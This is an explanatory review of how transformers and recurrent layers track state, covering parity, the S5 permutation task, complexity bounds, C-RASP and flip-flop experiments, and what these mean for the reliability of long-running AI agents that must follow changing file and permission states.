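# State-tracking shortcuts in transformers and the reliability of long-running AI agents

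## State tracking, shortcuts and agents: the basic ideas

State tracking means working out the current state of something from its starting state and a record of the changes since. A chess player does this when following a game from the printed moves. AI agents, programs in which a language model issues commands to a computer and reads the results, need state tracking for as long as they run, because the right command often depends on which files exist, which server is live and whether an earlier permission still holds. Most of these models are transformers, a type of neural network that can learn to predict the outcome of many changes without working through them one by one. This shortcut may be exactly right, but it may work only on the kind of input that the network met in training, and on other input the agent can act on wrong information about its surroundings.

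Suppose a server has two folders, `blue` with a test copy of a customer database and `green` with the live one. During a migration, an agent swaps the folders' names. A check fails, so it swaps them back. A scheduled script then swaps them again, and by the end of the afternoon they have been swapped several times. The user now tells the agent to delete the test copy, which is in `blue` if the number of swaps is even and in `green` if it is odd. An agent that relies on the description it read at the start will delete `blue` either way, so after an odd number of swaps it will delete the live database.

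The instruction is a state-dependent safety rule, meaning it permits an action only if the current state meets a condition. To obey it, the agent must either derive the state from the record or look inside the folders again (re-observation) before it deletes anything. Re-observation takes only one command here, but it helps only if the agent runs that command, the agent can tell from the contents which copy is which, and nobody renames anything between the look and the deletion.

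### States and updates

The *state* is the set of facts at a given moment that, together with later events, fixes what happens next. For the two folders it comes down to a single bit, whether the names are currently exchanged or not. Who renamed them, and at what hour, has no bearing on the result. An *update* is one event that changes the state. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, write the relation between the two as

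q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, σ_t)

Here σ_t is the t-th update, q_t is the state after it, and δ (delta) is a fixed rule that takes an old state and an update and returns the new state. Given a starting state q_0 and the updates σ_1 to σ_T, the task is to find q_T. Past updates affect later states only through q_{t−1}, so a system that keeps the current state can discard the history.

A light switch is about the smallest case, and *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) uses it as an example. The state is off (0) or on (1), and each input either flips the switch (1) or leaves it alone (0). If the light starts off, its states after the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 are on, on, off, on, on. Counting the flips also gives the final state, without working out the intermediate ones. There are three flips, an odd number, so the light ends up on. A number's parity is whether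 it is odd or even, and the task is also called parity. The folder job is a parity problem too.

Now put five people in five numbered rooms and let them swap.

| Event | Ann | Ben | Cal | Dee | Eli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Ann and Ben swap rooms | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Ben and Cal swap rooms | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Ann and Dee swap rooms | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Dee and Eli swap rooms | 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 |

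Counting no longer helps, because the order of the swaps matters. Swapping Ann with Ben and then Ben with Cal puts Ann, Ben and Cal in rooms 2, 3 and 1, but making the same swaps in the opposite order puts them in rooms 3, 1 and 2. Five people can occupy five rooms in 120 ways. Mathematicians call the set of all rearrangements of five items S5, so tracking five people through a series of swaps is called the S5 task. It is the standard hard test of state tracking. In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, Lee (2026) tests current models on nearly this task, using a document of up to 1,000 swaps followed by a question about everyone's room. Merrill and colleagues find the same structure in a program that exchanges entries of a list, in a story about people trading coins, and in chess when the record gives only the start and end square of each move.

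Both examples begin with a complete description of the state. An agent often has only partial information, so the most it can maintain is a *belief state*, a compact but sufficient summary of what it knows about its environment. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, give an example of a model failing to maintain one. They asked Google's Gemini 3 (Fast) to think of a number between 1 and 100. It answered that the number was lower than 60, then lower than 41, then higher than 70. To stay consistent, it only needed to track the range its earlier answers had left open, even if it had never picked a number.

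How hard a state is to track depends on what its updates do. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces a test set named StateBench and sorts updates into four levels of increasing difficulty.

| Level | Code | Name in the papers | What settles the current value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write-once | `let x = 4` | r-trivial | The one line that set it |
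| Overwrite | `x = 2` (after an earlier `x = 4`) | aperiodic | The latest line that set it |
| Self-referential | `x = x + 1` | soluble | Every increment since the last plain write |
| By reference | `x, y = y, x` | general finite | Every swap in order, including swaps among other variables |

Tracking the two folders belongs with parity on the third level of the table, because each exchange of names only flips one bit. With five folders that could trade names in any order, it would be the S5 task in the bottom row. Much of what an agent must know belongs higher in the table, such as an account number that never changes or a server address that someone has since replaced. The practical importance of the whole subject depends on how often real work involves the lower two rows.

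### Transformers, recurrent networks and visible reasoning

A transformer reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets every position draw information from any earlier position, and a small network then processes each position separately. One run through the stack, called a forward pass, produces one new token. Each layer processes all positions in the input at the same time, which makes transformers fast to train.

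Attention suits the upper two rows of the table, since it can search the whole text for the latest line that set x. It is less suited to applying updates to a running state. Information flows only from earlier layers to later ones, so the state after one update must sit in a later layer than the state before it, as Mozer and colleagues point out. A network that applied δ one update at a time would use another layer for every event and eventually run out, and an agent's transcript may record hundreds of events.

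A recurrent network has no such ceiling. It reads one input at a time and combines it with a stored hidden state, h_t = g(h_{t−1}, x_t), which has the same form as the rule for states. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) stress in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* that a transformer can recompute the state from the entire past at every position, so nothing forces it to keep a running state, whereas a recurrent network has only its hidden state and must update it as each input arrives. This makes recurrent networks slower, because T inputs take T steps in sequence. A recurrent formula also doesn't guarantee the ability to track state, since Merrill and colleagues prove that S4 and Mamba, which both have one, fall under much the same theoretical limits as transformers.

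A transformer can do more sequential computation if it writes out intermediate steps before its answer (visible reasoning, or chain of thought). Each token it produces becomes input to the next forward pass, so a result from the last layer can feed back into the first. According to *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), producing T output tokens puts the input through T passes in sequence instead of one. Without intermediate steps, according to *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), the architecture does vast parallel computation but little serial computation. Lee asked Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, for the arrangement of five items after two rearrangements. It was right in 96 of 100 cases when it could write out steps, but in only 3 of 100 when it had to answer at once. Most of the errors came from copying the second rearrangement as if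 it were the new state.

### The agent loop

An agent puts a second loop around the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Codex sends the model a prompt with instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with either a message to the user or a tool call, such as a command to list a folder. Codex runs the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

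Each query carries the whole conversation so far. The transcript is therefore a log of actions and observations, and the model has to recover the present state from it every time. For example, when the user changes the approval mode or the sandbox, which limits the files and networks the agent can access, Codex keeps the earlier permissions message and appends a new one. The transcript then holds two sets of permissions, and only the later set is valid. This is an overwrite in the table's terms.

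Transcripts also get shorter, because a model can take in only so many tokens at once (its context window). When a conversation passes a set threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items. If that list omitted one swap of folder names, the agent could not work out the current state from the rest and would have to check the folders again.

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, built a small version of the problem. Their agent must archive log files but never touch a locked file. Occasionally a message reports that a background job has toggled a file's lock, without giving the new value. The transcript always contains enough information to determine which files are locked, but after a toggle the agent has to combine several lines to work it out. The standard chat formats of the two Qwen models in the study also delete earlier reasoning from later prompts, so a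 conclusion about a lock is lost unless the model repeated it in its reply.

### Two senses of "shortcut"

Liu and colleagues define a shortcut as a way of computing the final state in far fewer sequential steps than there are updates. Formally, it is a family of networks, one for each sequence length T, whose depth grows more slowly than T. A shortcut need not introduce errors. For example, counting the flips of a light switch is a shortcut that gives its final state exactly.

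The rooms also have an exact shortcut. Together, the first two swaps in the table move Ann to Ben's room, Ben to Cal's and Cal to Ann's. The last two together move Ann to Dee's room, Dee to Eli's and Eli to Ann's. One can work out both pairs at the same time, without knowing who is in which room, then combine the results to get the bottom row of the table. Each round of combining halves the number of pieces, so ten rounds are enough for 1,024 swaps. MIT's *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios* (2025), an account of work by Belinda Li, Carl Guo and Jacob Andreas, compares the procedure to a tree whose branches combine neighboring steps.

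Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use the same word, "shortcut", for a faulty decision rule, one that does well on standard tests but fails under other conditions. For example, an image classifier recognizes cows on grass but misses them on a beach, because it has learned to detect the grass. Testing it on pictures from the same source as the training pictures cannot expose this rule, because the cows in those pictures are on grass too.

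An exact shortcut can become a statistical one when a network learns only part of it. The exact shortcut for parity is to add up the flips and then decide whether the total is odd. A transformer may do the second stage with something like a learned table, which has entries only for the totals that occurred in training. If a training sequence has 100 inputs and each is a flip with probability one half, more than 99 percent of totals lie between 35 and 65, so the table would have no entry for a sequence with 80 flips. Liu and colleagues observed that accuracy fell as the share of flips moved away from its training value, and they concluded that "partially-learned computational shortcuts can be statistical shortcuts". A step-by-step solution avoids this problem because it tracks only the current state, and training covers both values of the state many times.

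Joining in pairs is also limited by depth. The formal definition lets depth grow with the length of the input, but an actual model has a fixed number of layers. A network with enough layers for ten rounds of joining can track up to 1,024 updates exactly, but it lacks the layers for more.

### What counts as off distribution

Inputs are *off distribution* when they are rare or absent in training. The most familiar case is sequences longer than those seen in training, and staying correct on them is called *length generalization*. But the failure in the parity example occurs at an unchanged length, because the mix of updates differs from that in training.

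The gaps between relevant events also matter. In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) devised a task with three instructions: write a bit, ignore a bit, and read back the last bit written. They trained networks on sequences in which about 80 percent of the instructions were "ignore", then tested them on equally long sequences with 98 percent or 10 percent. At 98 percent, the last write may be far back, while at 10 percent it is surrounded by many outdated writes. An agent can face both conditions in the same task if it has to recall a permission from three hours ago and the current contents of a configuration file that it has edited six times in a minute.

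A model's accuracy can also depend on how a problem is worded. StateBench presents each problem in six forms, including program code, spreadsheet cells, people in rooms and "magic numbers" scattered through an essay. Small pretrained models scored nearly perfectly on write-once problems in the magic-number form but close to chance on the same problems written as spreadsheet instructions, even though applying the same δ solves both.

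Experimenters who train a small network know what is off distribution for it, because they wrote its training data. Outsiders can seldom tell which transcripts are unusual for a commercial model, so when they call one of its failures "off distribution", they are guessing at the cause.

### Kinds of evidence

Theorems about transformers apply to every network of a given design, regardless of how it is trained, and can show that a single forward pass cannot do a task once the input is long enough. Lee cautions that such a bound concerns inputs of unlimited length, so it does not establish why a model errs on a finite one. A proof that a network can represent a solution also does not mean that training will find it. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) compares strings built from the blocks ab and bbaa with strings built from ab and aabb. Transformers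 trained on strings of up to 50 letters can handle longer strings of one type much better than the other, and earlier theory does not explain the difference.

Small models trained from scratch show what training actually produces. Experimenters choose every sequence and can repeat the training as often as they like. Ebrahimi and colleagues, for example, report more than 200,000 runs. These experiments don't settle whether a six-layer network trained only on such sequences resembles a model trained on a large part of the internet.

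Researchers study models' internals to learn how they produce their answers. In probing, they test whether a simple model can be trained to decode the state from a network's internal activity. In activation patching, they replace part of that activity and record how the output changes. Patching provides evidence about what causes the output, whereas an accurate probe, as Mouseli and Moayedi note, does not show that the model uses the decoded information.

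Tests of large language models measure the systems that people use, but a wrong answer may have any of several causes. On Lee's 1,000-swap documents, for example, Nemotron-3-Ultra reached its output length limit every time and gave no final answer. We can tell little from these failures about whether the model had lost track of the rooms.

Experiments on agents can link a forbidden command to the agent losing track of the state, because the environment holds the true state and researchers can check every action against it. Researchers can also turn visible reasoning on and off to see whether violations change. The main weakness of these experiments is their small scale. Mouseli and Moayedi use a file system with four files, and their two main models have eight and nine billion parameters, so the setup is much smaller than a frontier model working on a production server.

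Reports of failed runs and accidents describe cases with real permissions and real losses, but they rarely include the model's internal activity or the number of comparable runs that ended well. Such a report can show that an agent acted on a false picture of its surroundings without showing whether a shortcut produced that picture.

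## What theory says transformers can track

Because a transformer's layers are fixed in number, it matters how many it needs to find the final state exactly, and how fast that number must grow with the number of updates, T. Liu and colleagues addressed this with four theorems. They let the width of the network grow no faster than a power of T, because a wide enough network could simply store the answer to every possible sequence. (Five people can make ten different swaps, so there are already 100 million sequences of eight swaps.)

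### Combining updates in pairs

Their first theorem shows that about log₂ T layers are enough for any finite set of states and any updates, because a transformer can combine updates in pairs. Suppose there are eight swaps among five rooms. Each swap can be written as a list of five digits, which give the new rooms of the people in rooms 1 to 5. In 21345, for example, the people in rooms 1 and 2 trade places and the others stay put. To combine two lists, we use each digit of the earlier list as a position in the later one and write down the digit found there. The first swap below moves the person in room 1 to room 2, and the second moves whoever is in room 2 to room 3, so their combined list starts with 3.

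| Swap | Rooms | List | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 21345 | | | |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | 13245 | 31245 | | |
| 3 | 1 and 4 | 42315 | | | |
| 4 | 4 and 5 | 12354 | 52314 | 35214 | |
| 5 | 2 and 5 | 15342 | | | |
| 6 | 1 and 3 | 32145 | 35142 | | |
| 7 | 3 and 4 | 12435 | | | |
| 8 | 1 and 2 | 21345 | 21435 | 45231 | 21543 |

The last entry is the net effect of all eight swaps. The people who started in rooms 1 and 2 have traded places, as have those from rooms 3 and 5, and the person from room 4 is back in room 4.

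Each layer of the transformer carries out one round. In layer l, attention at position t fetches the list from position t − 2^(l−1), and the small network that follows does the look-ups. Position 8 therefore fetches from position 7 in layer 1, position 6 in layer 2 and position 4 in layer 3. The other positions do the same in parallel, so the transformer computes the state after every update, but it never uses the arrangement after the seventh swap to find the one after the eighth.

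For five rooms, the construction needs two attention heads per layer and a vector of 12 numbers at each position. Twenty such layers can track more than a million swaps.

### Counters and memories

Liu and colleagues' second theorem shows that for many kinds of state, the depth need not grow with T. It uses a 1965 result by Krohn and Rhodes that any system with finitely many states can be broken into elementary parts. If the only parts are counters that add modulo some number and memories that keep the last value written, the system is called *solvable*, and a transformer of constant depth can track it.

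A single layer can act as either a counter or a memory. In a counter, attention weights all earlier positions equally, which gives a number proportional to the sum of the inputs. The small network after attention then converts that number into a remainder. In a memory, the attention score rises with position and drops wherever nothing was written, so the latest write gets the highest score.

The parts work in sequence, and each can use the results of earlier ones. For example, a file lock might have three commands: lock, unlock and toggle. One layer works out whether the number of toggles so far is odd or even. At each lock or unlock command, a later layer stores the new state and the parity of the toggle count. The current state is the stored one, reversed if the parity has changed since. This takes the same layers whether there are ten commands or ten thousand.

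Solvable systems include some in which the order of events matters. One example is a cart on a circular track that can either advance one station or turn around. Advancing and then turning leaves it at a different station than turning and then advancing. One layer can count the turns to get the cart's direction at every moment, and the next can add up the moves, counting them as positive or negative depending on direction. More elaborate stacks of such layers can track three or four people through any series of swaps. A transformer can also track independent parts of a state in parallel, so twenty unrelated file locks need no more depth than a single lock.

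A constant depth can still be large. Liu and colleagues' upper bound on depth grows as |Q|² log |Q|, where |Q| is the number of states. For five states this expression is about 58, before multiplying by an unstated constant, whereas combining a million updates in pairs takes only 20 layers. Their upper bound on width grows at least exponentially with the number of states. Particular systems may need far less depth and width than these bounds.

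The third theorem gives one example, a line of n positions with a wall at each end. A pool of servers behaves this way if an agent can add or remove one machine at a time, between a minimum and a maximum size. Requests that would cross a limit have no effect, so adding up all the requests can give the wrong size. But every request since the pool was last at a limit must have taken effect, so the current size is that limit plus the net change since then. Attention can search for the last time at a limit from all positions in the sequence in parallel, and two layers are enough for any n and T. The two-layer construction needs an extra operation that picks out a maximum. Without it, the network has to be much wider or somewhat deeper.

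### Why five items are different

This approach first fails when five people are swapping rooms. Liu and colleagues' fourth theorem shows that no transformer with constant depth, polynomial width and numbers of about log T bits can exactly track any non-solvable system once T is large enough, unless the complexity classes TC0 and NC1 are equal.

Both classes are defined by circuits, which are fixed networks of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path through it. Antonelli, Ertel and Skapinakis (2026), in *Applicative theories can count*, associate TC0 with threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size, and NC1 with polynomial-size circuits whose depth grows logarithmically with input length. A threshold gate takes any number of inputs and switches on when enough of them are on, so it can count in one step. A gate in an NC1 circuit takes a small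 fixed number of inputs, usually two. Combining updates in pairs fits the NC1 pattern, but a constant-depth transformer with log-precision numbers can compute only what TC0 circuits can.

The link to rearrangements comes from a theorem that Barrington proved in 1986. The answer to a yes-or-no question can be encoded as a series of swaps that applies a fixed rotation, a, to five items if the answer is yes and leaves them in place if it is no. A second question can be encoded the same way with a different rotation, b. Suppose we run the first series, then the second, then the reverse of the first, then the reverse of the second. The swaps cancel if either answer is no, but if both are yes, a suitable choice of a and b leaves a third rotation of all five items. The combined series therefore computes "and", and because its result is also either a rotation or no change, it can be used as part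 of a longer series. Repeating this converts any NC1 circuit into a series of swaps of polynomial length, so a constant-depth network that solved the S5 task could solve every problem in NC1. With three or four items, the construction fails after a few levels of nesting because the swaps cancel whatever the answers are. Groups in which this happens are called solvable.

Most complexity theorists believe that TC0 and NC1 differ, but nobody has proved it. According to *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026), proving a super-polynomial lower bound against general TC0 circuits remains a central open problem, and there are no strong bounds even for threshold circuits of depth three. AI-written proofs have recently settled other famous questions about computation. On October 7, the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of papers by an unreleased OpenAI model, contained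 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, but no title in that part of the list announces a separation of TC0 from NC1. A proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, followed in November. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes that the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional classes.

### The four levels, defined

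*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* uses the Krohn–Rhodes parts to formally define the four levels of update. It treats the updates and all their combinations as a *monoid*, a set in which any two elements combine into another element of the set, and one element changes nothing when combined with any other. Tracking a state means computing the product of a long string of elements.

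At the write-once level (r-trivial), xM = yM implies x = y, where xM is the set of everything that further updates can turn x into. If x can become y and y can become x, they must be the same, so no change can be reversed. The basic component is a switch that stays on once it is on, such as a record of whether a user has ever revoked a permission.

Overwriting breaks this condition because x can change from 4 to 2 and back to 4. But repeating an overwrite makes no further difference. The overwrite level (aperiodic) requires that repeating any element eventually makes no further difference, so for each element a there is some n with a^n = a^(n+1). Its basic building block is the flip-flop, a memory that keeps the last value written.

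A toggle never settles down in this way, because an odd number of toggles always leaves a different state from an even number. The self-referential level (soluble) adds counters modulo a prime number, so it covers exactly the solvable systems. Updates by reference may also involve parts that no combination of counters and memories can reproduce. The smallest such part is the set of 60 rearrangements of five items that can be made with an even number of swaps. Each level contains all the easier ones.

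The paper's next results cover what different architectures can track. They require a single network to be correct at every length, a stricter standard than that of Liu and colleagues, whose theorems allow a different network for each T. What a network can track depends heavily on how precisely it stores numbers. To average over n positions, it has to represent quantities as small as 1/n, which a fixed number of bits cannot do beyond some length. With log precision, the number of bits grows in proportion to log n, which is slow enough that 20 bits can number a million positions. Mixed precision means a fixed number of bits everywhere except in the sums inside attention.

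| Architecture | Precision | What one network can track at every length |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, standard attention | Fixed | Exactly the write-once level |
| Transformer, standard attention | Mixed | All of the write-once level and part of the overwrite level |
| Transformer, standard attention | Log | Nothing beyond the self-referential level, if TC0 ≠ NC1; exact extent unknown |
| Transformer, averaging hard attention | Log | Exactly the self-referential level, if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
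| Gated DeltaNet, no negative eigenvalues | Fixed | All of the overwrite level and some self-referential problems; exact extent unknown |
| Gated DeltaNet, negative eigenvalues allowed | Fixed | All four levels |

Averaging hard attention is an idealization in which a position attends equally to all positions that tie for the highest score and ignores the rest. One such layer can act as a memory, and eight can act as a counter modulo a prime. A system built from several of these parts can be tracked with the sum of their layers. The top row of the table depends on how the arithmetic is done. With the usual way of adding floating-point numbers, a fixed-precision transformer can also track some overwrites.

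### Gated DeltaNet and negative eigenvalues

Gated DeltaNet is a recurrent layer that some newer language models use in place of attention, or alongside it. It stores values in a matrix S, each under a key, and changes the matrix at every token:

S_t = α_t (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) S_{t−1} + β_t k_t v_tᵀ

Here k is the key, v is the new value, α controls how fast old contents fade, and β sets the strength of the write. Suppose k has length 1 and α = 1, so nothing fades. With β = 1, the bracketed term erases whatever the matrix holds under k and the last term writes v in its place, so a single layer can overwrite a stored value.

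If β can go up to 2, the layer can also toggle stored content. The matrix in brackets multiplies the content stored under k by 1 − β, which is one of the matrix's eigenvalues (the factors by which it stretches or shrinks particular directions). At β = 2 this factor is −1, so with v = 0 the update reverses the content's sign. With the same setting and the key (1, −1, 0, 0, 0)/√2, the update swaps the first two rows of S and leaves the others alone. A layer that holds one person's name in each row can therefore follow the S5 task one swap at a time. Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues can track any system with finitely many states, unlike S4 and Mamba, which Merrill and colleagues placed under much the same limits as transformers.

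When β stays between 0 and 1, the layer has no negative eigenvalues and never flips a sign. Grazzi and colleagues proved in 2025 that such a layer cannot compute parity if multiplication is exact. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark* gives a construction that does compute parity, using the errors that arise when the layer rounds numbers to multiples of 1/25. The implications for real models are unclear. The construction shows that a theorem about exact arithmetic can fail on actual hardware, and layers without negative eigenvalues learned self-referential updates in the paper's training runs.

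### From "can represent" to "will generalize"

Length generalization is a stricter requirement than representation. The best current account of which tasks satisfy it uses C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting. A C-RASP program counts the earlier positions that satisfy some condition and compares the counts. It can then use the results of those comparisons as conditions for further counts. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* reports an earlier result by Huang and colleagues (2025) guaranteeing length generalization for everything C-RASP can express. There is strong evidence that transformers fail to generalize on tasks outside C-RASP, but it comes from experiments rather than proof.

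C-RASP accounts for the gap in length generalization between strings built from ab and bbaa and strings built from ab and aabb. For strings built from ab and bbaa, let h be the number of a's minus the number of b's so far. Over the block bbaa, h takes the values −1, −2, −1 and 0. The first time h is −1, the next letter has to be b, and the second time it has to be a. A program can distinguish the two cases with a second tally that adds 1 wherever h is −1 and subtracts 2 wherever h is −2. This tally is 1 at the first −1, 0 at the second, and 0 after every complete block, however long the string.

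With the blocks ab and aabb, h passes through 1 in two different situations, but counting how often h takes each value no longer distinguishes them. For example, h takes each of the values 0, 1 and 2 as many times in the valid string aabbaabb as in the invalid string abaababb.

*Algebraic Decomposition Theory* turns the idea into a general test. While Krohn and Rhodes built systems from memories and finite counters, the paper uses chains of counters that range over all the integers, and it proves that these chains correspond exactly to C-RASP. The test applies to regular languages, the sets of strings that a machine with finitely many states can recognize. Given any regular language, an algorithm decides whether it is in C-RASP in time polynomial in the size of the language's monoid. In the paper's experiments, the result was better than earlier classifications at predicting which languages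 transformers generalize on.

C-RASP includes the whole write-once level. It cannot count modulo a number, so it cannot express parity or the S5 task. More surprisingly, it cannot express the flip-flop, even though a single attention layer can represent one. Liu and colleagues' construction of the flip-flop suggests why. The attention scores of two writes in neighboring positions differ by c/T, where c is a constant built into the weights and T is the input length. When the input becomes a hundred times longer, the difference shrinks to a hundredth, and attention spreads from the latest write to older ones. The theorem avoids this by choosing a larger c for longer inputs, but a trained network's weights are fixed.

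For agents, this matters more than the limit on S5. An agent may rarely need to follow five items through hundreds of swaps, but it constantly has to find the latest permission, server address or version of a file. The theory does not guarantee that it will still do so correctly in transcripts longer than those it trained on. Such failures may be rare, and the theory does not predict how often they happen.

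### Sensitive functions

Another problem with parity is that its *sensitivity*, the number of inputs that would each change the answer if altered alone, is as high as it can be. In a record of 1,000 possible toggles, altering any one of them reverses the result. With overwrites, only the last write and whatever comes after it can typically affect the answer. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark* cites a general result that sensitivity grows more slowly than input length for problems in the first two levels of the hierarchy, and at least in proportion to input length for problems beyond them.

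This counter is awkward for attention to implement because averaging gives each input little influence on the result. In Liu and colleagues' version, one extra toggle among 1,000 inputs changes the attention layer's output by 1/2,000, and the small network after it must give opposite answers for values this close together. Their bound on the weights that network needs is 4nT + 2 for a counter modulo n over T inputs, or about 8,000 here. A slight error in the weights is enough to make the answer wrong.

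Hahn and Rofin (2024) proved in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* that transformers whose output is sensitive to many parts of a long input occupy isolated points in the space of possible weights. Such functions are hard to learn because training moves through that space in small steps and tends to end up in broader regions, where less sensitive functions lie. Transformers can also fail on functions with low sensitivity, such as the flip-flop.

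How much this matters in practice depends on how sensitive real tasks are. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark* measured the sensitivity of programs in CruxEval, a test of short Python functions, by counting the steps at which changing a variable could alter the final output. Many programs scored very high and many very low, which the paper takes as a sign that tracking beyond the overwrite level matters for ordinary code. This inference is a little loose, because the general result concerns how sensitivity grows with length, and a five-line calculation can depend on every step without being difficult.

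### What visible reasoning adds

All the limits so far apply to a single forward pass. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that a transformer can recognize every regular language if it can write out a number of intermediate steps proportional to the input length. This result covers the S5 task because the task has finitely many states.

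In the construction, the model solves the problem step by step in writing. It writes down the state after the first update. Each later pass reads the latest state and the next update, looks up the new state in a finite table and writes it down. The depth needed for each pass does not depend on T. If the model could combine eight updates in one pass, it could write the state only after every eighth update, reducing 1,000 written states to 125, but the number would still grow in proportion to T. According to the same paper, a number of steps that grows only as log T adds little to what a transformer can do.

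This result, too, is about what some transformer can represent. In every pass the model has to find the newest state it has written and the first update it has not yet processed. The newest state is at the end of the text, but the update may be thousands of tokens back among many similar ones. A single wrong look-up corrupts the states after it, unless a later overwrite happens to repair them. The theorem does not apply to an agent that does not write out the steps.

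### How far the theorems reach

Liu and colleagues' fourth theorem applies once T is "sufficiently large", but it gives no number. Their first theorem provides a 20-layer network that tracks five people through a million swaps in one pass. Large language models have dozens of layers and vectors of thousands of numbers, so a model that gets a document of 1,000 swaps wrong has enough layers in principle, though it may be using them for other things.

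The outcome of training is a more likely explanation. The network in the first theorem is unusual, and training might never produce it. For 1,024 updates, the bound on its weights is roughly 30,000, and the small networks inside it have three layers, while those in a standard transformer have two. The theorem is therefore good evidence that this kind of tracking is possible, but poor evidence about whether trained transformers can do it.

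The theorems also count a network as tracking state only if it gives the correct state for every possible sequence. A network that errs on one sequence in a billion fails this standard, so a model may be proven unable to track state and still almost never err in practice. Someone deciding whether to let an agent delete a database needs to know the error rate on the transcripts the agent will actually see, which these theorems don't provide.

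Only some of these results depend on the unproved conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ. If TC0 and NC1 were equal, constant-depth transformers for the S5 task would exist, though perhaps at an impractical size, and the result limiting log-precision transformers to the self-referential level would no longer hold. The method of combining in pairs, the limits at fixed and mixed precision, and the results on C-RASP and Gated DeltaNet would be unaffected. The conjecture hardly matters for agents that mostly deal with overwrites.

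A more practical gap is that the theory assumes a finite set of states, fixed in advance. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark* leaves open how to extend the hierarchy to an unlimited number of variables. The formal levels therefore do not yet cover an agent that keeps adding variables by creating files, processes and user accounts as it works.

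## What small models learn when trained to track state

Liu and colleagues also trained small transformers to track 19 systems, including parity, the line with a wall at each end, and the S5 task. The networks had 1 to 16 layers and followed the design of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Each training sequence had 100 random updates, and the network had to give the state after every one.

For every system, at least one network got more than 99 percent of the states right on new sequences of the same kind. Memorization cannot explain this, because training used at most a million sequences, while even the parity task has 2^100 possible sequences (about 10^30). Networks needed more layers for systems in which the order of updates matters, in line with the theory.

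These figures come from the best of 20 training runs, because Liu and colleagues wanted to know whether training can find such solutions at all. Runs on parity and S5 varied widely, and in some of them accuracy fell again as training continued, so a single run may not do as well.

### Unfamiliar counts and lengths

The same networks became less accurate on parity as the share of ones (the flips) moved away from one half. This is expected if they count the ones and have learned the answer only for totals that occurred in training. The number of ones among 100 fair bits has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of √(100 × ½ × ½) = 5. A sequence with 90 ones is therefore eight standard deviations above the mean, which occurs in roughly one in 10^17 sequences. A million training sequences would contain, on average, fewer than one with 74 or more ones.

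To check this explanation, Liu and colleagues sorted the test sequences by their number of ones. As expected, accuracy fell at counts that were rare or absent in training. This is good evidence that the network was counting ones, but it is indirect because it comes from the pattern of errors rather than the network's internal activity. An LSTM (long short-term memory), a type of recurrent network, made no errors on the same tests.

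Longer sequences caused a similar failure. On parity and on a task with nested brackets, the transformers' accuracy dropped sharply on sequences longer than those in training. This is partly because a transformer receives a signal for each position in the input, and it has not seen the signals for later positions in training. Liu and colleagues randomly shifted the positions during training so that the network would see all the signals used in the test. This helped but did not restore full accuracy, and neither did removing the signals.

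They also varied how much of the state the training data revealed. When the data showed only part of the state at each step, such as the position of one of the five items in the S5 task, accuracy still reached 99.6 percent. But when they withheld the state entirely at most steps, the transformers could fail to learn the S5 task, whereas the LSTM learned it at every rate of withholding they tried. Ordinary text resembles this second condition, since people seldom restate a situation after each change.

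### Occasional errors in a one-bit memory

Liu and colleagues' flip-flop experiments tested whether models could recall the latest value of a bit, a skill agents need far more often than computing parity. Each sequence had 256 instructions to write, ignore or read a bit. The main model was a transformer with six layers and 19 million parameters.

Transformers could look perfect on new sequences from the training distribution. But they made scattered errors on more than 300,000 sequences in which 98 percent of the instructions were "ignore", and they also made errors on sequences with frequent writes. The error rate varied a lot between networks that differed only in their random starting point, and at different times in the same training run. Liu and colleagues call these errors *attention glitches*.

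Every sequence in these tests could also have occurred in training. One training instruction in ten was a write, so for a read more than 100 instructions into a sequence, the chance that none of the previous 100 was a write is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. In the sparse test, only one instruction in a hundred was a write, which raises the chance to 0.99^100, or more than a third. The same case would still occur occasionally in ordinary use, but failures on it would barely change an average accuracy score.

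A short memory would not fully explain these errors. A network that looked only at recent text would also fail in the sparse test, but most of the distant reads were correct, and errors also occurred in the dense sequences, where the last write is close by. Liu and colleagues suggest that attention can instead spread too thinly over a long input, or settle firmly on the wrong write unless the weights satisfy an exact condition. They prove that both can happen in simplified networks, but the proofs do not show how much each contributes to the errors they observed.

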